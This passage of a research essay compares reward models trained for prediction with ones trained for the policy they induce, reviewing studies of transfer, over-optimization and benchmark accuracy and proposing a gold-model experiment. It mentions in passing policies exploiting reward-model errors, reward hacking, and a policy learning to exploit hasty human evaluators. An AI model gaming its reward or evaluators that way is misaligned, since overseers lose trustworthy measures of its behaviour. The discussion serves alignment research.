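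Shang and colleagues found a similar dependence when a program computes the reward. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to obey two instructions in the same answer, such as beginning with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction obeyed, and the other gave a full point only for obeying both. When the model initially obeyed one instruction much more often than the other, the half-point reward could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When it initially obeyed both about equally often, either reward tended to work well. But from some unequal starts, the model learned both instructions quickly with the half-point reward, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

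How developers use the policy after training also matters, because a reward suited to one use can train the wrong policy for another. For example, an erratic policy might give an excellent answer (worth 2) 20% of the time and a useless one (worth 0) otherwise, while a steady policy always gives an adequate answer (worth 1). The steady policy scores 1 however it is sampled. The erratic policy averages 0.4 if users see a single sample, 1.66 if they see the best of eight, and almost 0 if an attacker tries eight times and keeps the worst answer.

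Balashankar and colleagues show exactly how the best training reward depends on this last step. The reward for each answer should equal the rate at which the final win rate would rise if the optimal policy gave that answer slightly more often. But the optimal policy also depends on the reward, so developers would have to solve for both together. This is impossible in practice for a language model because the calculation covers every answer the model could give.

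A practical approximation also makes the reward model easier to reuse. Developers first make the scores depend only on how answers rank, as in the earlier example with the dangerous response, then apply a curve suited to best-of-n, worst-of-n or another procedure. For a broad class of procedures, and with some simplifying assumptions, a good curve depends only on the procedure, not on the language model or the reward model, so developers can keep the reward model and change only the curve when the procedure changes. This helps when the scores have the right order but the wrong spacing. An increasing curve cannot correct misspecification that puts a worse answer above a better one.

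### Prediction-trained rewards fail to transfer too

The objection counts against decision-aware training only if prediction-trained rewards transfer better, and they often transfer badly. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested rewards learned from comparisons by maximum likelihood, the usual method. During reward learning, an agent trained on the current reward and supplied new behavior to compare. The researchers then froze the reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch. They call it a *relearning failure* when the new agent does badly by the true reward although the original agent did well.

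In one test with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied how long the original agent trained while the reward was being learned, from 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward. When the original agents trained longer, they performed better, but the new agents performed worse. Their explanation is that almost all of a skilled agent's comparisons are between good runs, so the reward contains little information about how to get from bad running to good running, which a beginner needs. Extra training did not have the same effect in their experiments in a simpler grid world.

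The grid world showed how much the details of a reward model can matter. It had two rooms, and the agent earned true reward for staying in the inside room. The original agents rarely went outside, so the comparisons gave little information about rewards there. With a single network as the reward model, some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. With the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original.

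Averaging helps because it shrinks false peaks in the reward. Suppose the reward inside is 1, and a network's errors at 100 unvisited locations outside vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.6. The largest error is typically about 1.5, which is enough to draw the agent outside. Averaging five independent networks reduces it to about 0.67, below the reward inside. Real networks can share errors, and averaging then helps less. The original agents performed about equally well with one network or five, so a developer who judged the reward only by the policy trained alongside it would have had no reason to prefer the average.

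A reward model can also transfer despite having learned the wrong rule. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the true reward in a grid where an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal square. The agent covers the square when it arrives, and the network had learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible. In a new grid with two goals, one always remained visible, so the network's output at a goal was close to 0. But its outputs elsewhere were slightly negative, and agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The researchers point out that if the grid had contained an object that removed all the goals, the agent would have been drawn to that object instead.

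*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) reports a more recent success, in which a reward learned for landing a simulated spacecraft still trained a good policy after the researchers added wind. Whether such a reward still works after a change seems to depend heavily on what changed.

Misspecification creates the possible advantage of decision-aware training, and it also weakens the main argument for expecting prediction-trained rewards to transfer to new policies. That argument is that if the model family contains the true reward, the same parameters fit every policy best, given enough data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that the true reward lies outside the family. The best-fitting parameters then depend on which responses are compared,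 so a reward model fitted to the initial policy's responses is generally not the best fit for a later policy's.

None of these experiments with language models includes a decision-aware reward model. The most direct comparison comes from a related problem, where the learned model predicts how the world responds to actions and the reward changes after training. *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) compares models trained for prediction with models trained for the decisions they lead to.

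In the simplest test, an agent can move in two directions. A step takes it 1.5 units in the first direction or 5 units in the second, but the model must use one step length for both. Maximum likelihood gives the average, 3.25. The training reward depends only on the first direction, so decision-focused training gives a length near 1.5. The new rewards also favor going far in the second direction, with a heavy penalty beyond 13. At position 10 in that direction, an agent using 1.5 expects its next step to end at 11.5, but it lands at 15 and is penalized. An agent using 3.25 expects to reach 13.25, so it stays put. The decision-focused model got much worse as the reward differed more from the one used in training, and maximum likelihood tended to transfer better.

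Training a model for prediction did not always lead to better decisions. The same researchers used a linear model to plan doses in a chemotherapy simulator. The model trained by maximum likelihood predicted the drug's concentration with a typical error of 0.14, compared with 3.94 for the decision-focused model, but it led to poor treatment policies. So a model can predict more accurately in a new setting and still lead to worse decisions there.

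Sharma and colleagues also prove bounds on how much each kind of model can lose. For a decision-focused model evaluated on a reward it did not train on, the bound is γ·r_max/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and r_max is the largest possible reward per step. With γ = 0.9 and r_max = 1, this is 90, although no policy can earn more than 10 in total. The bound therefore provides no useful guarantee after the reward changes, but it does not show that the model will do badly.

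### Training for a range of uses

Developers who know how they might use a reward model can train it for all of those uses at once. They would choose the θ that gives the highest average true value over a set of policies and optimizers, weighted by how often each is likely to be used.

Sharma and colleagues do this with rewards. Their robust method maximizes average performance over a range of rewards while requiring good performance on the original one. This is possible because many models are equally good for the original reward but differ on others. In the two-direction test, the method did nearly as well across the range as any model with a single step length could, and it lost almost nothing on the original reward. In the chemotherapy simulator, the original reward balanced shrinking the tumor against side effects. When the new reward restricted treatment to between four and six doses,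 the robust model's plans reduced the average tumor diameter by about 35%, compared with 20% for the ordinary decision-focused model. When patients could tolerate more doses, both models' plans reduced it by about 50%.

The four-response case has the same kind of slack under full maximization, where every negative θ gives the same result. But choosing among negative values doesn't help, because they also all give the same result under best-of-n. Robust training therefore has to compromise. If developers use full maximization half the time and best-of-2 the other half, the average value is 0.92 for a positive θ, 0.93 for a negative one, and 0.95 for θ = 0, which picks at random. The best single reward model for both uses is therefore the random one, although two separate reward models would average 1.02.

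Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) had more success with a flexible reward in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* They built on Singh and colleagues' search for optimal rewards, but their reward was a neural network that takes an agent's whole history as input. They trained it over many simulated lifetimes, each with a new task and a randomly initialized policy. In one set of tasks, an agent had 200 attempts to find and then return to an invisible goal that moved between lifetimes. A useful reward had to encourage the agent to explore until it found the goal and then go straight there on later attempts.

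The learned rewards also worked for other kinds of agents and for agents whose actions had different effects, while methods that transferred a policy did not generalize well. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a reward captures what an agent should achieve, which changes less between agents than how to achieve it. Starting each lifetime with a different policy presumably helped, because a reward that worked for only one starting policy would have scored badly. The experiments used grid worlds, and the researchers knew the true reward in every lifetime.

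To train a language model's reward model over a range of uses, developers would need an outer objective that estimates true value for every combination of policy and optimizer they include. With five language models and three optimizers, they would have to evaluate every candidate reward model on 15 combinations. Averaging over these combinations also doesn't protect against a use that nobody thought to include, such as the free reset action in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*.

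### Retraining or discarding the reward model

Developers could instead accept that a reward model suits only one policy and train a new one when the policy changes. Ackermann and colleagues do this for prediction-trained models by giving more weight to old comparisons between answers the current policy is likely to produce, then refitting. Doing so after every policy update would take too much computation, so they refit once or twice during training. They measured how often another reward model, standing in for human judgment, preferred the trained policy's answers to reference answers:

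| Task | Language model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot answers | Pythia, 1 billion | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot answers | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 66.1% | 69.5% |

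The gains on summaries are large, but better-fitting reward models may account for only a small part of them. After each refit, the method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the initial one. In a single-run test on summaries, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. To keep a few comparisons from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues raised each comparison's weight to the power 0.001, which made the weights almost equal. Even a weight of a million becomes 1.014.

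*Cooper* (2025) describes a method that updates the reward model alongside the policy and combines it with rule-based rewards. The method performed better than either kind of reward alone and reduced the reward hacking that often arises with a fixed reward model. However, the updates use an outside language model, so the result depends on that model's outputs as well as on the retraining.

Both methods retrain the reward model for prediction. Repeating decision-aware training takes more human judgments because each new policy needs its own measurements of true value. At the earlier estimate of 24,500 judgments to test five candidate reward models, repeating it for six new language models a year would take about 147,000. But a developer doesn't have to repeat it for every step of a training run, because decision-aware training is based on the policy that the whole run produces and so already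 accounts for how the policy changes during it.

The transfer objection is much weaker if developers use each reward model for one run and then discard it, because they keep the policy and don't need the reward model to train another one. McKinney and colleagues consider this reply for prediction-trained rewards and accept that it may be enough when a developer only needs a policy that works passably in its training environment. They object that the method then amounts to learning a policy, with the reward function only as an aid. Used this way, the method gives up one reason for learning a reward, which is to train a better agent later with a stronger algorithm.

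That loss matters less if developers also keep a prediction-trained reward model. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a tunable setting of the learning algorithm. For reward models, this would mean keeping the prediction-trained model as a reusable estimate of what people prefer and training a decision-aware model for each run. But decision-aware training could not take its outer objective from the reusable model, because it would then reproduce that model's errors.

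## Experiments that could settle the question

The evidence lacks a direct comparison between a prediction-trained and a decision-aware reward model that learn from the same labels and guide the same language model. Researchers already have most of what they need to run one, because they have a standard way of simulating true value.

### Simulating the truth

In the gold-reward method, researchers define true value as the score given by a large reward model, the gold model. They use it to label comparisons, fit smaller reward models (the proxies) to those labels, and then run an optimizer against a proxy. Because the gold model can score any answer, including one that no annotator has seen, researchers can track true value under this definition throughout optimization.

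The method goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 comparisons for proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion. As optimization got stronger, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy's score kept rising, a pattern known as *over-optimization*. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold score is approximately

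best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the KL penalty). For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels both led to better gold scores.

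Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the gain depends on the number of labels. In their simplified model, each response's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain is at most

σ √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons and p is the probability that a given response suits a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is large, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The limit holds for every way of using the comparisons, so decision-aware training can't exceed it either, provided that researchers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards. But independent rewards give a reward model no pattern to generalize, so the theorem doesn't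 address misspecification.

Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gain under best-of-n grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest proxies, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, though log M explained almost as much, at 99.0%.

The same rise and fall appears when the judges are language models. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a cheap judge to grade its answers against written criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost about 20 times as much graded the model's answers to test questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score on the same answers climbed to 72%. A constant bias in either judge can't explain this divergence, because it would only shift that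 judge's whole curve up or down. But errors in the stronger judge that change with the policy could explain it, and the curves alone can't rule that out.

Over-optimization is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. An experiment therefore has to test each reward model at several strengths of optimization.

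These curves show that reward errors can be harmful, but not whether the errors come from misspecification or too few labels, or what a different training method would have achieved. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of data. If that were true in general, predictive accuracy would be a good target and δ would be small. But all their proxies were trained for prediction, so they never tested a reward model that predicts less accurately but induces better behavior.

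### From benchmark accuracy to behavior

Benchmark studies give indirect evidence. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% on most of the benchmark. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance under best-of-16 sampling.

The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with PPO against 17 reward models. Very low-scoring reward models gave worse results, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 all raised the policy's average on nine tasks from 54.1 to about 60. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different models, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. In these cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models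 barely helped. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a top reward model's recipe rather than use the model itself.

The plateau has two possible explanations. The better reward models may have corrected only harmless errors, which would mean κ is near zero, or all the reward models may share an error that makes the policy much worse, which would mean κ is large. We can't tell which is right because nobody knows the best score this policy could have reached. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint across several training settings for each reward model, which would hide differences in how soon over-optimization begins.

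Reward models with similar accuracy can induce very different behavior. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out a judgment instead of producing a score. Their accuracy on RewardBench 2 pairs was almost the same, 88.5% and 87.9%, but the policy trained with the slightly more accurate one collapsed, while the other policy kept improving. The more accurate reward model gave unsound reasons for 37% of its correct choices, compared with 20% for the other. This is only one pair of reward models, and they differ in many ways.

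*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found better agreement between accuracy and policy quality. Of four judges trained from the same starting model, the one with the highest average accuracy on seven benchmarks also produced the best policy on all three tests of behavior. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a benchmark built around what individual users want predicts performance under best-of-n and PPO better than earlier personal-preference benchmarks do. So accuracy can be informative about the resulting policy if the test resembles the eventual use and the reward models are otherwise similar.

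The study closest to premise 2, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), used a gold judge with 32 billion parameters to train smaller judges of creative writing. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before giving a verdict, while others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings the policies trained with them reached a lower peak than those trained with verdict-only judges. Some earlier checkpoints of a judge also produced better policies than later, more accurate ones. Choosing a checkpoint by the policy it produces is a crude form of decision-aware training, and in those cases it would have selected a less accurate judge.

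That result depends on the gold judge, and a smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of smaller judge differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned. None of these studies trained a reward model's parameters for the behavior it induces.

### A comparison on equal labels

The first stage of the missing experiment doesn't require reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 training prompts and 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. From such a pool, researchers can directly calculate the KL-penalized policy and its average gold score. Aouad and colleagues used this calculation to evaluate reward models. But the average gold score also varies smoothly with the reward model's parameters, so gradient descent could train a reward model to maximize it, using roughly as much compute as ordinary reward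 model training.

The experiment would have three arms. All of them would get the same comparisons and the same ratings, which are gold scores for single responses:

| Arm | Use of the comparisons | Use of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Fit a reward model by maximum likelihood | Fit the same reward model to the ratings by least squares |
| Decision-aware | Fit a starting reward model by maximum likelihood | Adjust it to raise the rated value of the induced policy |
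| Direct | Fit the same starting reward model and optimize a policy against it | Train that policy further on the ratings, without a reward model |

If the decision-aware arm were the only one with the ratings, it could do better because it had more information. The direct arm tests whether a decision-aware reward model generalizes from the rated responses to other responses better than the policy does without a reward model.

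The prediction arm should choose its settings and stopping point by predictive loss on held-out labels. Choosing them by gold score would make the arm a decision-aware method. Researchers could add that version as a fourth arm with little extra work, by training several reward models for prediction and keeping the one whose policy has the best ratings. Shang and colleagues offer a suitable measure, the percentage of the best available gain lost by picking a given reward model.

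To vary how misspecified the reward model is, researchers could define the true value of a response as

(1 − m) · s + m · g,

where s is the score from a fixed small network of the same design as the proxies, and g is the score from a large gold model. At m = 0, the family contains the truth, and fitting for prediction should do best. As m increases, the truth moves toward something the small network may be unable to express. Researchers should rescale the scores to keep their spread the same, because labels would otherwise become noisier or cleaner as m changes. They should also check that some error remains with very large numbers of labels, since a proxy may be flexible enough to fit the large model too.

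Two other sources of misspecification need their own tests, with m kept at 0. In one test, the simulated annotators favor long answers or overlook differences that are hard to check, so the Bradley–Terry model does not hold. In the other, two groups of annotators follow different gold models, and an answer's true value is the average of the two models' scores. The number of comparisons could range from 600 to 300,000, as in Aouad and colleagues' experiments. Optimization strength could range from best-of-4 to best-of-4,096, which corresponds to KL divergences from 0.6 to 7.3.

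Researchers should test every reward model with every optimizer and on several language models. They need to measure how much performance each type of reward model loses in a new use, because those trained for prediction often transfer badly too.

A second stage would repeat the most informative conditions with actual reinforcement learning. A pool of 8,192 responses will usually miss a harmful response that occurs once in a million samples, but a long training run might find it. Saxena and colleagues have already trained reward networks through the policies they induce, using only 500 preference queries per run from a simulated teacher, but researchers would have to replace the likelihood used in that work with a measure of true value. *PoEM* (2026) could reduce the number of training runs by combining policies trained on some reward models to predict the result of training on another. In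 one test, it used policies trained on five smaller reward models to predict the policy trained on an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its prediction was closer to the actual policy than a second training run was on 325 of 347 prompts.

### Reporting κ as well as δ

In a simulation, researchers can keep adding labels until regret stops falling, and the remaining regret is an estimate of κ. For best-of-n, they can measure regret against the value obtained by selecting with the true scores.

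Suppose true scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 responses then has a true score of 1.77 on average. If the prediction-trained model's picks average 1.41 even with unlimited labels, and the decision-aware model's picks average 1.50, then κ_fit is 0.36, κ_int is 0.27 and δ is 0.09. Changing the training method would recover a quarter of the loss. With the same δ but a κ_fit of 0.09, it would recover all of the loss.

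Researchers should also report the difference in regret at each number of labels, since the prediction arm can have lower regret with few labels even if δ is positive. With unlimited labels and accurate ratings, δ can't be negative, so a clearly negative estimate would mean the decision-aware search had failed to find a good reward model.

Detecting small differences requires many runs. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, an experiment needs about 16 runs per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. With five runs per arm, the difference would have to be about 0.09 for the same chance of detection.

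### Which results would support which view

Before running the experiment, researchers should decide how large a δ would justify the extra cost of decision-aware training. The main outcomes would then be fairly easy to interpret:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| δ is large for most sources of misspecification, and the decision-aware arm beats both others at realistic numbers of labels | The argument for decision-aware training |
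| κ_fit is near zero although the reward model fits the true scores badly | The objection that most errors are harmless |
| κ_fit is large but δ is near zero | More flexible reward models or more informative labels, with ordinary training |
| The decision-aware arm is ahead on its own optimizer and behind the prediction arm on others | The objection that the advantage does not transfer |
| The direct arm does as well as the decision-aware arm or better | Using ratings to train the policy itself |

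For developers who use each reward model for only one run, the comparison with the direct arm matters more than transfer, because the reward model has to produce a better policy than training directly on the ratings would.

The question might also have no general answer. In the operations research problems, the better method depends on how large the misspecification is compared with 1/√n, where n is the number of data points. Researchers could check whether the same rule holds for reward models. They would measure misspecification as the distance between the true scores and the scores that maximum likelihood approaches with unlimited labels, multiply it by the square root of the number of labels, and find the value at which the two training methods perform equally well. If that value is about the same for every source of misspecification, optimizer and language model, developers could use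 it to predict which method suits them. If it varies by a factor of a hundred, they would have to test their own case, and knowing that reward models are always misspecified would give them almost no help in deciding how to train one.

One check is to replace the ratings in the condition with two groups of annotators with more votes, which don't record how strongly people feel. A flexible reward model should then have a large κ and almost no δ, as in the 60/40 case. If the decision-aware arm still did much better than the prediction arm, it would probably be getting information about true value that the prediction arm lacked.

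Researchers should also repeat the experiment with flawed ratings. For example, the simulated raters could add a bonus for a confident tone, while the final evaluation uses the gold scores without it. Increasing the bonus would show how much error in the outer objective cancels the advantage of decision-aware training. This may be the most useful result for developers, since they don't have exact ratings.

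### What simulated values leave out

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures only the mismatch between a reward model and its labels. It misses the mismatch between the labels and what people want, as when an annotator prefers an answer that only looks right. A gold model also gives every answer a single score, so the experiment can't test whether human values fit on a single scale.

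Agreement with people on ordinary data does little to close this gap. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge agreed with 79% of preferences inferred from readers' votes on Reddit stories, but that doesn't show how well it judges the unusual stories a policy writes after long optimization. A gold model and a proxy may also make similar errors, particularly if they started from related language models, and the simulation would then understate the damage. Most importantly, researchers choose m in a simulation, so they can learn how δ depends on m but not which value of m describes people.

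Human evaluation could address part of this. Researchers would ask people to compare answers from the three arms' policies twice, first quickly and then after reflection, with time to check sources and read the best objections to each answer. The quick judgments would supply the training ratings, and the reflective ones would be used only for the final evaluation. If the decision-aware arm won on quick judgments but lost on reflective ones, it would have learned to exploit hasty evaluators. A win on both would be the first direct support for the argument from human judgment.

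Reflection is slow, so the time an experiment takes depends on the size of the difference researchers want to detect. If people prefer one policy's answers 55% of the time, about 785 comparisons give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, compared with 4,900 if they prefer them 52% of the time. Careful judges can still be wrong, and if they disagree after reflection, researchers have to choose how to combine their verdicts.

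Delayed outcomes, such as exam results, don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answers. Researchers could randomly assign students to tutors trained by each method and compare the students' exam results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 60% to 65%, they would need about 1,470 students per tutor. The delay is less of a problem here than in training because researchers have to wait only once. But a tutor could raise the pass rate and leave students less interested in the subject, so researchers would have to decide in advance which outcomes to measure and how much weight to give each.
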